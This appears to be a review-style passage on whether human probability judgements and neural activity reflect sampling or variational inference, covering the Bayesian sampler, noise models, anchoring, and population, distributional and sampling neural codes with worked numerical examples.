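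Giving people more time should help too, because a sampler can use it to draw more samples. *On the role of time in perceptual decision making* (2015) tests this with static images, comparing people's errors with how uncertain they say they are. A few samples estimate the posterior's width poorly, so reported uncertainty should match actual errors better as people draw more. The paper concludes that people spend most of their decision time improving their internal representation, not taking in new evidence. This fits sampling, but a variational observer who improves a belief step by step might show the same trend.

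Showing each frame for longer in Lange and colleagues' task might distinguish the sampling account from the variational one. If the brain used the extra time to draw more samples before updating its belief, it would subtract the prior more accurately, and the bias towards early frames should shrink. In their mean-field variational model, extra updates on each frame strengthen the bias unless the model also takes smaller steps. The experimenter would have to keep the information in each frame constant, for example by making longer frames fainter, because clearer frames would weaken the bias under either account.

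## Judgement and choice experiments that compare the accounts

In perception experiments people often come close to the Bayesian ideal, but the probabilities they state can break the laws of probability. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported that people often think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is an error, known as the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Psychologists call this *conservatism*, a word they also use for revising beliefs too little.

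Sampling alone doesn't explain these errors, because an event's share of independent draws is right on average. A sampling theorist therefore needs something else.

### From a few draws to a number

Zhu and colleagues begin with someone at a village fair who wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand, and who remembers only one throw, which succeeded. If this person reported the share of remembered throws that succeeded, they would have to say that success was certain. By the same method, a lottery player who has always lost would have to say that winning is impossible.

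In the model that Zhu and colleagues call the *Bayesian sampler*, people temper the share with a general expectation about probabilities. If S out of N draws favour an event, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b)

The number b works like adding b imaginary draws for the event and b against it. If b is 1, the person treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand and puts the chance of hitting the coconut at 2/3. If b is below 1, the person expects most events to be either very likely or very unlikely.

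With ten draws and b = 1, an event with a true probability of 0.9 gets an average estimate of (9 + 1)/12, or 0.83, and an event with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.17. This pull toward 0.5 is conservatism, and it makes estimates from small samples more accurate overall if b roughly matches how probabilities are distributed in the world.

The same adjustment can produce the conjunction fallacy. Checking whether an imagined person is both a bank teller and a feminist takes more work than checking one description, so people may imagine fewer cases in the same time. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.08 for "feminist bank teller". With ten imagined cases for the first and five for the second, the average estimates are 0.17 and 0.20, so their order is wrong. If the true probabilities were further apart, the order would usually be right. This could explain why people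 sometimes commit the fallacy less often than chance would predict. A rival model, in which people average the probabilities of "bank teller" and "feminist", can't explain that without further assumptions.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later model from the same group, extends the adjustment to questions with several possible answers. People give Sunday a higher probability when asked whether it will be hotter than every other day next week than when asked which day will be hottest. The first question suggests two possibilities and the second seven. Suppose the true probability is 1/7 and a person takes five draws, then adds one imaginary draw for each possibility. The average estimate is 0.24 for the first question and 0.14 for the second.

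The Bayesian sampler is Bayesian only in a limited sense. With no draws, it gives a probability of 0.5 to "icy", to "icy and frosty" and to "icy and not frosty", although the last two should add up to the first. Zhu and colleagues point out that a person with consistent expectations would give consistent answers on average, so they would not commit the conjunction fallacy more often than chance. They suggest that people use the same adjustment for every question because it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination.

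### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had already explained many of the same errors without a prior. In their *probability theory plus noise* model, a person counts remembered cases but misreads each one with a small probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

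Misreading pulls estimates towards the middle because a rare event has more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread. The average estimate equals the Bayesian sampler's when d = b/(N + 2b). With ten draws (N = 10) and b = 1, d is 1/12, and an event with a probability of 0.9 again gets an average estimate of 0.83.

Costello and Watts tested the model by combining judgements so that the biases should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

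P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the four true probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. If d is 1/12, the average estimates are 0.33, 0.58, 0.25 and 0.67. All four are wrong, but before rounding the first two have the same sum as the last two. Costello and Watts found that when they subtracted the last two judgements from the first two, people's average result was almost exactly zero. In other combinations, the bias from one judgement should remain, and they found a roughly constant error, as predicted.

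The cancellation is good evidence against the idea that people use an unrelated rule of thumb for each question, because nothing would make the errors of such rules cancel. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, because Costello and Watts's model predicts it too, and they stress that their model covers simple probabilities and does not involve Bayes' rule. Since the Bayesian sampler also predicts the cancellation, the result doesn't distinguish between people misreading their memories and people adjusting for having so few of them.

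### Telling noise from a prior

The two models make different predictions about how people estimate conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, people count the frosty days they remember, then the ones that were also icy, and can misread both. In the Bayesian sampler, they imagine frosty days directly. If 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty and 8 per cent are both, the correct answer is 0.8. When d is 1/12, the noise model predicts an average estimate of 0.46 and the Bayesian sampler predicts 0.75.

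Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about icy and frosty weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. For each pair, they calculated four combinations of judgements that should equal zero if the noise model is right. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also gave the best account of each person's average judgements for 40 people, and the noise model did for 18.

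A second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, gave less clear results. The combinations were near zero, which is consistent with both models. The Bayesian sampler fitted most people's averages better, but the noise model fitted individual responses better if people could take more than about 20 draws. Zhu and colleagues concede that a noise model in which people imagined frosty days directly would make the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against one way of calculating conditional probabilities than against noise.

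The variability of people's answers is more informative. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, note that misreading happens while people are collecting cases, whereas the Bayesian adjustment happens afterwards. If something never happens, a person who misreads memories sometimes counts a few occurrences and sometimes none, so their answers vary, while a Bayesian sampler always counts none and gives the same small number. The table assumes ten draws and a d of 1/12.

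| True probability | Average estimate, both models | Standard deviation, noise model | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In both models, answers vary most near the middle of the scale. This rules out a fixed rule with the same amount of random error added to every answer. It also conflicts with Costello and Watts's original version, in which a person goes through every stored memory each time, so misreading is the only source of variation and affects all events equally. Sundh and colleagues tested a more favourable version, in which people draw a new sample for each answer.

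In four experiments, people answered every question three times. Three of the experiments were about the weather and one was about future events, such as an early general election. In all four, variability fell towards zero before the average estimate reached 0 or 1, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The best-fitting number of draws was between about three and seven. The values of b were between 0.24 and 0.35, close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had derived from how often different probability phrases, such as "doubtful" and "likely", occur in English.

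This is the best evidence so far for an adjustment after sampling, but it has limits. The pattern was statistically significant in only 76 of the 323 participants when each was tested individually, though three answers per question provide little data for such a test. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that people could also misread memories, which their method can't detect. Models in which people represent probabilities as noisy log odds can also produce the pattern with suitable settings. Rounding might contribute too, since someone who answers "5 per cent" to every question about a rare event will show no variability at a value above zero.

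With such small samples, the model also allows far fewer distinct answers than people give. Someone who takes three draws with b = 0.3 can answer only 0.08, 0.36, 0.64 or 0.92. Zhu and colleagues reply that people add noise when they turn a result into a number, and may give less weight to draws that resemble earlier ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the model harder to test against individual answers.

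### Two kinds of unpacking

The Bayesian sampler also offers another explanation of the unpacking effect. In the study mentioned earlier, people's separate answers for three kinds of natural death added up to 0.15 more than their single answer for all of them. Local sampling could explain this difference, but pulling each answer towards the middle is enough to produce it. The three separate answers contain three upward adjustments of d and the single answer contains one, so the total should exceed the single answer by 2d. The observed difference implies a d of 0.075, which is within the range of 0.04 to 0.08 that Sundh and colleagues estimated from other questions. The same reasoning explains why people's answers for an event and its opposite add up to one on average.

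Local sampling is more useful for explaining how people answer a single question whose wording mentions examples. People give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", but a lower one if the example is a shampoo bottle. The events are identical, so an adjustment that depends only on the true probability and the number of draws can't make the answers differ. Dasgupta and colleagues' local chain can, because it starts from the example. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, in which mentioning examples makes people consider possibilities they would otherwise overlook. It explains why the baby bottle raises the estimate, but not why the shampoo bottle lowers it.

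### Choices, confidence and response times

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* combines the adjustment with local sampling and a rule for when to stop. Suppose a person briefly sees a cloud of dots. Each draw is a possible number of dots, and successive draws tend to be close together. The person can then answer several questions:

- How many dots were there? They report the latest draw.
- How probable is it that there were more than 25? They take the share of draws above 25 and adjust it as before.
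- Were there more than 25? They keep drawing until one answer leads by a set number of draws.
- How confident are they in that choice? They report the adjusted share of draws that support it.

In the sampling model, a person's response time depends on how many draws they take. In the standard model of an ideal decision-maker, who collects evidence until it reaches a fixed strength, confidence depends only on that strength. In the sampling model, it also depends on how long the decision took. If a person needs a lead of two and the first two draws agree, their confidence is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 per cent. If they stop at 51 draws to 49, it is only 51 per cent. People are less confident in their slower decisions. But when an experimenter asks them to be more careful, they become slower and more confident. The sampling model explains this by assuming that they then require a larger lead. With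 a lead of four, a person whose first four draws agree is 83 per cent confident.

The model also explains why mistakes are slower than correct answers in hard tasks where accuracy matters. Because successive draws resemble each other, the evidence is strong on some trials and weak on others, and weak evidence makes decisions slower and less accurate. In easy tasks where speed matters, mistakes are often faster than correct answers. In the model, this happens because a bias towards the previous trial's correct answer can settle a quick decision before much evidence has come in.

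Small samples may also be why people state ranges that are too narrow. The range between the lowest and highest of five independent draws will contain a sixth only two thirds of the time, so someone who reports that range as almost certain to contain the answer is overconfident. People do much better when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer. In the model, they do this by counting the draws that fall inside the range, which gives the right share on average. The model corrects probabilities for small samples but leaves ranges uncorrected, which is a little awkward.

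In simulations with one set of parameters, the model produces effects in the right direction, but these results don't show how well it fits each person's data. Psychologists knew about the effects before the model was built. *Drift-diffusion models*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary, can also produce both slow and fast errors if the strength of the evidence and the starting point vary between trials. The sampling model has the advantage of producing these effects, and the biases in stated probabilities, from the same few assumptions.

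### Anchors that attract and repel

The stopping rule also explains why estimates sometimes move away from a comparison value, which earlier sampling accounts of anchoring could not explain. Suppose a person has to say whether there were more than 25 dots, and 70 per cent of their draws are above 25. If the draws are independent and the person stops when one answer leads by two, they will answer "more" about 84 per cent of the time. The last draw always supports the answer they choose. If draws above 25 average 28 and draws below 25 average 22, the average of all draws is 26.2, but the average last draw is 27.1. A person who reports the last draw as their estimate therefore moves away from 25 on average.

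A distant comparison value has the opposite effect. If the chain starts at 60, almost every early draw supports the same answer, and the person stops while the chain is still too close to 60. The model therefore predicts repulsion from near values and attraction to distant ones, which matches the University of Warwick results for both perceptual judgements and general knowledge. The explanation depends on people reusing the draws from their choice when they make the estimate. An experimenter could test it by asking some people to choose after a fixed time instead of when they feel ready, which should remove the repulsion but not the anchoring.

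### The pattern in the noise

If sampling causes variability, the form of the variability should reveal something about the sampler. Sanborn and colleagues describe experiments in which people tried to press a key every three seconds, up to a thousand times, without feedback. Ordinary response noise would produce independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution. People's errors differed from this in three ways:

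- Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were far too large for a bell-shaped distribution. Changes that should have been three standard deviations from the average were about five away.
- Errors depended on errors many trials earlier. The dependence was stronger than in independent noise but weaker than in a random walk, where each error adds to the last.
- Large changes tended to follow large changes, although their direction was hard to predict.

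The MCMC algorithm with several chains, described earlier, produces all three of these patterns, while independent sampling from a fixed bell-shaped distribution produces none. The algorithm can't quite match the size of people's largest changes unless the distribution it samples from also has unusually many extreme values. In a task where people predicted prices, the algorithm fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling.

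The University of Warwick group notes that earlier theories predicted either the large changes or the long-range dependence, but not both. A single explanation for both is therefore an advance. But pressing a key at regular intervals requires little inference, and slow changes in attention or tiredness could also make errors depend on much earlier ones. The argument would be stronger if the same person's noise had the same structure in a timing task and in a task that clearly required weighing evidence.

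Choices between gambles raise a further problem. People who see the same pair of gambles twice reverse their choice about a quarter of the time if the two are worth about the same, but rarely if one is plainly better. For example, a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10 is better than one with a 10 per cent chance of £30 and a 15 per cent chance of £10. In two studies, people reversed only 2.4 and 5.5 per cent of such choices.

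Comparing a few imagined outcomes of each gamble can't explain these choices. Someone who imagined one outcome of each and picked the gamble with the larger one would choose almost at random. Someone who compared average winnings would have to imagine about 700 outcomes of each gamble to contradict themselves as rarely as 5.5 per cent of the time. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people instead sample a way of valuing money, since the better gamble wins under any sensible valuation. People might also just notice that one gamble is better.

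### Saying the draws aloud

Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to observe the draws more directly in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*. In two experiments, 52 and 51 participants saw pairs of gambles and spent two minutes typing possible outcomes, as if drawing marked balls from a jar and putting them back. They then chose which gamble to play.

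Overall, people produced rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom, but their first responses did not show this bias. They also avoided repeating an outcome immediately, which might explain the bias. If a gamble pays £4 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, someone who never gives the same answer twice in a row will alternate between the two outcomes and produce each half the time, but their first answer will be unaffected.

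Theories in which people sample outcomes in proportion to their probabilities could therefore be right about the first draw and wrong about later ones. Someone who decides after one or two draws would be little affected, but someone who thinks for longer would give rare outcomes too much weight. The lack of repetition also counts against a plain Metropolis chain, as it did when people named random heights.

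People tended to choose the gamble whose typed outcomes had the higher average utility. This fits the idea that imagined outcomes guide choices, but already liking a gamble might also have led people to think of its better outcomes. Spicer and colleagues don't claim that typed outcomes match mental samples exactly. People asked to imagine random draws may avoid repetition because they think it looks less random, even if their private thoughts repeat often.

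### New calculations or learned answers?

The Bayesian sampler describes how people turn a belief into a number. Base-rate neglect arises earlier, when they combine the evidence with what they already know. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a positive test is nine times as probable in patients who have it. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so after a positive test the probability of disease is 50 per cent. Someone who gives the base rate half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the prior odds, will say 75 per cent, while someone who underweights the evidence in the same way will say 25 per cent. Psychologists have found both kinds of error.

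In 2020 Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman proposed that amortised inference explains why people sometimes neglect base rates and sometimes revise their beliefs too little. In this account, people rely on a learned mapping that works best for familiar problems. It predicts that people will learn to rely on the evidence and neglect base rates if the evidence varied much more than the base rates in their past problems. People with the opposite experience will revise their beliefs too little. Dasgupta and colleagues supported this account with an experiment in which they produced each error by changing the mix of problems.

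The clinic problem distinguishes this explanation from the models of stated probabilities. The Bayesian sampler and the noise model both pull answers towards one half, so if the correct answer is one half, they predict no average error for any number of draws. They can't explain why practice would move the average to 75 or 25 per cent. The adjustment in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* changes with experience, but it favours the last correct answer and does not alter the relative weight of base rates and evidence.

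A local chain that stops early could be wrong in either direction, but its error should depend on where it starts and shrink with more time. An amortised answer should depend on the problems a person has practised, and more time should help only if they work the problem out again instead of relying on the learned answer. An experimenter could therefore give two groups different practice, mention either "disease" or "no disease" first in the clinic problem, and vary the time limit. If people sample locally, the order of the words should matter most under time pressure. If they use a learned mapping, the difference between the groups should remain even without time pressure.

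## Whether neurons carry samples or parameters

Sampling and variational inference often lead to the same choices, so behaviour alone may never distinguish them, but brain recordings might. If the brain samples, its activity should move from one plausible interpretation to another, and that movement should carry information. If it fits a distribution instead, its activity should specify parameters such as a mean and a variance, and any random movement would be noise.

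Haefner and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether neurons carry samples or parameters, and they wrote their 2024 paper to work out where their views really conflict. They compare three *neural codes*, rules that link neural activity to probability distributions.

### Three codes

In a *probabilistic population code* (PPC), the firing rates of a group of neurons (the number of impulses each produces per second) determine the logarithm of a distribution. For an unknown z, such as the width of a block, the belief q is given by

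log q(z) = Σ hᵢ(z) × rᵢ + constant

where rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, and hᵢ(z) is how much each unit of that rate adds to the log probability of z. Higher rates usually mean more certainty. If one width is three times as probable as another, doubling every rate makes it nine times as probable.

In a *distributed distributional code* (DDC), each firing rate is an average over the belief:

rᵢ = Σ φᵢ(z) × q(z)

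The sum runs over every value of z, and φᵢ(z) is the rate at which the neuron would fire if the brain were certain of z. Suppose a neuron would fire 20 times a second for a 50 mm block and 10 times a second for a 55 mm one. If the brain gives the two widths probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the neuron fires 17 times a second. Many distributions can give the same set of rates, so recovering the whole distribution takes further assumptions. But decisions often depend on an average, such as an expected utility, which a weighted sum of the rates can approximate directly.

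In a *neural sampling code*, the activity at each moment is a draw from the posterior. In the simplest version, each neuron stands for one unknown, and after n moments the belief is

q(z) = (1/n) × Σ δ(z − r⁽ᵏ⁾)

where r⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activity at moment k and δ puts all the probability on a single value. Theorists disagree about whether the draw is a neuron's firing rate, the voltage across its membrane, or simply whether it fires.

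### Multiplying and averaging

Inference relies on two operations. Combining independent pieces of evidence means multiplying probabilities, and marginalisation means averaging over unknowns.

PPCs make multiplication easy because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they stand for. For a Gaussian belief, the two parameters a PPC carries are 1/variance and mean/variance. In the block problem, these are 1 and 50 for sight, and 0.25 and 13.75 for touch. Neurons can add each parameter across the two senses to get 1.25 and 63.75, which describe a belief with a mean of 51 mm and a standard deviation of 0.89 mm, the same as the ideal observer's.

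DDCs make averaging easy. Suppose a person doesn't know which of two blocks they have picked up. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is the small one, which is 40 ± 2 mm wide, and a 30 per cent chance that it is the large one, which is 60 ± 2 mm wide. A DDC whose neurons carry the averages of z and z² can weight the activity for the two blocks by 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the correct mean and standard deviation. The same step in a PPC gives a confident belief in a width that neither block has. The table shows what happens if neurons can only form weighted sums:

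| Operation | Correct belief | PPC | DDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine sight and touch | 51 ± 0.89 mm | 51 ± 0.89 mm | 51 ± 2.4 mm |
| Average over two possible blocks | 46 ± 9.4 mm | 46 ± 2 mm | 46 ± 9.4 mm |

Neurons that can also multiply their inputs could combine evidence with a DDC. They could marginalise with a PPC if they also divided the result by the total activity of a group of neurons. Haefner and colleagues consider both operations biologically plausible, so ease of computation is a weak argument for either code. Many algorithms alternate between multiplying and averaging, and the brain might use a PPC in some groups of neurons and a DDC in others.

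With a sampling code, the brain can marginalise just by ignoring the neurons for unknowns that don't matter, as the commuter ignored the other bicycles. Combining evidence is also simple. In *Langevin sampling*, each new value is the old one plus a small step up the slope of the log posterior, plus random noise. When the current width is z, sight contributes (50 − z)/1 to the slope and touch contributes (55 − z)/4. These cancel at 51 mm, just as the errors cancel in predictive coding. But the noise keeps the value moving, and over time the standard deviation of the samples comes close to the correct 0.89 mm.

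Sampling takes time. Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, take one draw to last about 20 milliseconds. At that rate, a 400-millisecond glance would provide only 20 draws.

### Likelihood or posterior, and of what?

Whether neurons carry samples or parameters is a separate question from whether they carry the likelihood or the posterior. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known theories answer them together. In the classic probabilistic population code (PPC), the primary visual cortex (V1) carries the likelihood, and later areas add the prior. In the usual sampling theory, feedback from higher areas brings the prior into V1, which samples from the posterior.

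But a PPC can carry a posterior too. The prior for the block, 45 ± 2 mm, has parameters of 0.25 and 11.25. Adding these to the totals for sight and touch gives 1.5 and 75, so the mean is 75/1.5 = 50 mm, as before. So if an animal's expectations change activity in its V1, this is evidence that V1 carries a posterior, but V1 could be using either samples or parameters.

Researchers also have to decide which variable the neurons represent. One candidate in V1 is tilt, because neurons there respond to edges at particular tilts. Higher contrast reduces uncertainty about tilt, so if the neurons sampled tilt, each should respond to a narrower range of tilts as contrast rises. Instead, the range stays about the same, and the responses grow by roughly the same proportion at every tilt. A DDC for tilt also has trouble explaining this result. But Haefner and colleagues point out that sampling models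 do predict it if the neurons represent how strongly small striped features are present in the image. A failed prediction may therefore be due to the theorist's choice of variable rather than the code.

### Activity in the dark

Neurons in the visual cortex remain active in complete darkness. Sampling theorists propose that these neurons are sampling from the prior, because the posterior is the same as the prior when the senses provide no evidence.

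The theory also predicts that, if the brain has an accurate model of the world, each pattern of activity should be as common in the dark as it is on average across natural scenes. Suppose 30 per cent of natural scenes make the brain 90 per cent sure that an edge is present at some location, and the rest make it 10 per cent sure. Its average belief is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so if its model is accurate, its prior must also be 0.34. The same holds for combinations of edges.

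Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, tested this by recording from the visual cortex of awake ferrets at different ages. Spontaneous activity became more like the activity evoked by natural scenes with age, as expected if the brain has to learn what scenes are like. In mature ferrets the two were statistically indistinguishable. The growing similarity was specific to natural scenes, so the visual cortex probably doesn't just produce the same patterns whatever the animal sees.

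The result is harder to explain with the other codes. A DDC predicts that average firing rates should match, but not whole patterns. If two edges often occur together, a DDC's neurons for those edges should rise and fall together as scenes change. In the dark, both should fire at steady, intermediate rates, varying only through noise. In a PPC, activity relates to the logarithm of probability, so even the averages need not match. Some networks that use PPCs do produce brief patterns resembling evoked activity, but the code doesn't require them to.

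Newer recordings make this evidence harder to interpret. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* reports that the spontaneous activity of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice partly reflected what the animal was doing, and that similar signals appeared across the forebrain. The response to an image added to this ongoing activity instead of replacing it. In *Not so spontaneous*, Avitan and Stringer (2022) reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that spontaneous and sensory-driven patterns differ. They also reported that movement-related patterns emerge during development and diverge from sensory-driven activity, whereas in the ferrets spontaneous and sensory-driven activity grew more alike.

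A sampling theorist could reasonably reply that a running mouse expects to see different things from a resting one, so its prior should change with its movements. Neural activity in the dark should then match the activity evoked by scenes the mouse sees while behaving the same way, which the ferret experiment did not test. The theorist could also say that only some dimensions of the activity carry the samples. An experimenter would then need to identify those dimensions before making the comparison, because otherwise the theorist could pick the ones that match.

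The wiring of V1 might also explain the similarity without any inference. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections* describes a circuit model in which connections between neurons with similar preferred orientations produce both structured spontaneous activity, like that seen in ferrets, and many responses to images. This doesn't rule out sampling, since the wiring may be how the brain stores its prior. The circuit is also a model of the adult cortex, so it doesn't explain why the similarity increased with age.

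### Why the same image gets different responses

A neuron in the cortex responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. According to PPC and DDC theorists, this variability is noise or comes from small changes in the animal's belief. In a sampling code, it reflects the animal's uncertainty. The variability drops when an image appears, as it should in a sampling code if the image makes the animal less uncertain.

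In 2016 Gergő Orbán and colleagues developed a more detailed version of this account, in which V1 samples the strength of each of a set of local features in an image. The brain also has to infer a multiplier, much like contrast, that all the features share. Haefner and colleagues report that the model was consistent with how firing and membrane voltage in V1 depend on the stimulus. In 2021 Dylan Festa and colleagues found further support in macaque recordings.

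PPC theorists often cite a different regularity, which is that for most neurons in sensory cortex, the variance of the number of impulses roughly equals its mean. A constant ratio between the two is one way to satisfy the requirements of a PPC. But the ratio can't distinguish a PPC from a sampling code, which produces nearly the same ratio if each impulse is a yes-or-no sample. Suppose a neuron has a 10 per cent chance of firing in each of 20 independent moments. The mean number of impulses is 2 and the variance is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the ratio is 0.9. Successive samples tend to resemble each other, which raises the ratio.

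Variability shared by two neurons provides a more demanding test. When the same image is shown repeatedly, random fluctuations in the two neurons' responses often rise and fall together, which is called a *noise correlation*. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* (Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli, 2025) used Orbán's type of model to predict how noise correlations change when an image gets larger.

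A larger image provides more information about the multiplier. An analysis of 10,000 natural images showed that nearby features usually share a multiplier, while distant features are often better described by separate multipliers. A larger image should therefore reduce the shared uncertainty of neurons that respond to the same part of the scene, and the uncertainty private to each neuron when they respond to different parts. If the shared variance is 2 and the private variance is 8, the correlation is 2/10, or 0.2. Halving the shared variance lowers the correlation to 1/9, or 0.11, while halving the private variance instead raises it to 2/6, or 0.33.

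Farzmahdi and colleagues tested these opposite predictions in nine recording sessions with four anaesthetised macaques. The larger images lowered the average correlation from 0.109 to 0.089 when both neurons responded to the centre of the image, and raised it from 0.047 to 0.052 when one of them responded to a region further out. Both changes were in the predicted direction and did not depend on changes in firing rate. The predictions came from statistics of natural images, with no parameters fitted to the recordings, so this result is stronger evidence than a good fit from a model adjusted afterwards to the same data.

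However, the effects were much smaller than in the model, where an example pair with a shared multiplier fell from 0.96 to 0.78. Circuits in which neurons divide their responses by the activity of their neighbours might also produce both changes. Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest that V1 could use such circuits to carry out the inference, but a brain that doesn't sample could also have them.

### Expectations from higher areas

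Csikor and colleagues looked at how higher visual areas influence V1. They trained a two-level network on patches of natural images, without fitting it to neural data. The lower level learned to detect local edges, as neurons in V1 do. The upper level learned to recognise textures, as neurons in the next visual area, V2, do. A decoder trying to identify which of 15 textures an image showed was right 88 per cent of the time using the upper level's activity, but only 19 per cent of the time using the lower level's.

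The upper level also sends feedback that acts as a prior for the lower one. In the Kanizsa illusion, four discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a square that isn't there. The network's edge detectors responded to these illusory edges about 70 per cent as strongly as to real ones, compared with 23 per cent when the discs were rotated so they no longer suggested a square. When the researchers removed information about the image from the upper level, feedback no longer boosted the response. In macaques, responses to illusory edges appear late, as expected if they depend on feedback.

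Feedback should also affect noise correlations. If the texture is ambiguous, the upper level's interpretation will vary, making the activity of groups of edge detectors rise and fall together. These groups will differ between images. In the network, scrambling the images to destroy their higher-level structure made the correlation patterns more alike across images. Earlier recordings from V1 in two macaques show a similar change.

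These results support the idea that V1 carries a posterior and that feedback supplies part of the prior. They are weaker evidence for sampling, which Csikor and colleagues assumed when they compared the network with neurons. The network uses variational inference to compute the parameters of a distribution, then draws samples from it to simulate activity. Its lower level treats the edges as independent once the upper level's interpretation is fixed, so all the correlations it predicts come from changes in that interpretation. A brain could also combine variational inference with sampling, but the experiments don't show that it does.

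### Reading uncertainty from the brain

Some researchers instead try to measure uncertainty on a single trial. In Edgar Walker and colleagues' 2020 experiment, macaques sorted tilted patterns into two categories, one with a narrower spread of tilts than the other. The researchers used a neural network to estimate how probable the activity in V1 would be for each tilt. When this likelihood was broad, leaving more doubt about the tilt, the monkeys changed their decision boundary accordingly.

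This is evidence that the uncertainty in V1 matters for behaviour. But random changes in a belief affect both neurons and choices under all three codes, so Haefner and colleagues don't count the result as evidence for any one of them.

In 2015 Ruben van Bergen and colleagues ran a similar study with people instead of monkeys, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They used activity in the visual cortex to estimate a probability distribution over the tilt of a pattern that people viewed. When the distribution was wider, indicating more uncertainty, people's reports of the tilt were more variable.

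Singletary, Gottlieb and Horga (2024), in *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate*, looked for a brain area that combines a prior with new evidence. Twenty-three people in a scanner judged the probability that they were in a portrait gallery or a landscape gallery. They saw the prior probability of each gallery, one picture from the gallery they were in, and the proportions of portraits and landscapes that gallery might contain. The prior and the strength of the evidence varied independently over 120 trials.

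People used both the prior and the evidence but gave them too little weight. In log odds, the average weight was 0.66 for the prior and 0.50 for the evidence, whereas a Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. If a prior of 80 per cent and a picture from an 80:20 gallery both favour portraits, the correct answer is 94 per cent, but these weights give about 83 per cent.

Activity in a region towards the back of the left hemisphere rose with the probability people reported. It also rose separately with the prior and with the likelihood, which is evidence that the region reflects their combination. People whose brain activity followed the correct posterior more closely tended to give less distorted answers (correlation of 0.44).

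The region therefore plausibly combines the two, but the study can't show how its neurons do so. Each fMRI measurement averages over many thousands of neurons and several seconds, so rapid samples and steady parameters could look the same. Singletary and colleagues also gave people probabilities as numbers, and the brain may handle these differently from the uncertainty in a blurred image.

### Why most findings fit every code

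Haefner and colleagues reviewed the neural evidence available in 2024 and concluded that all three codes could explain most of it, at least qualitatively. The possible exception was the similarity between spontaneous and evoked activity, which they thought much harder to explain with PPCs and DDCs. Their agreement on this is somewhat more credible because they favour different codes. But the exception depends on the ferret result, and Avitan and Stringer's objection applies directly to that result.

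The main problem is that every prediction depends on a generative model as well as a code, so if a prediction fails, either could be wrong. The same network can even follow different codes, depending on the question a researcher asks about it.

Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, proved this for a simple model of V1. In the model, an image is a sum of small features plus noise, and each neuron samples the strength of one feature. An experimenter who records the neurons, however, usually wants to know about the tilt of a striped pattern. The proof goes roughly as follows:

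1. Average each neuron's samples over time, and add up the features in those proportions. The result is a reconstruction of the image.
2. Compare the reconstruction with what the pattern would look like at each possible tilt. If the noise is Gaussian, the log probability of a tilt falls in proportion to the squared difference between the two.
3. Expand the square. The only term that depends on both the tilt and the neurons is the overlap between the pattern and the reconstruction, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' average activity.

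The log probability of each tilt is therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' average activity. This is the definition of a PPC, so the activity of neurons that sample features is also a PPC for tilt. Suppose one neuron's feature matches vertical stripes and another's matches horizontal ones, each with an overlap of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. If their average activity is 3 and 1, the log odds of vertical are 2, which is a probability of 88 per cent. Doubling the activity to 6 and 2 raises the probability to 98 per cent.

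The variance of the samples reflects uncertainty about the features, but uncertainty about the tilt depends only on the samples' average. Adding noise to an image to make its tilt harder to judge therefore won't necessarily make neurons' responses more variable, even if the neurons are sampling.

The proof strictly requires infinitely many samples and a simple model of images. Shivkumar and colleagues don't claim that the model is a particularly good description of V1. The weights also depend on the images, so another brain area would need to learn new weights for each type of pattern. Still, the result shows that finding a PPC for tilt is not evidence against sampling.

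In 2023 Richard Lange, Ralf Haefner and others drew a more general distinction between encoding, which is how the brain's beliefs about its own variables produce activity, and decoding, which is what that activity reveals about a variable such as tilt. Sampling codes and DDCs are usually accounts of encoding and PPCs of decoding, so some of the evidence for each may be compatible with the others.

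### Experiments that could tell them apart

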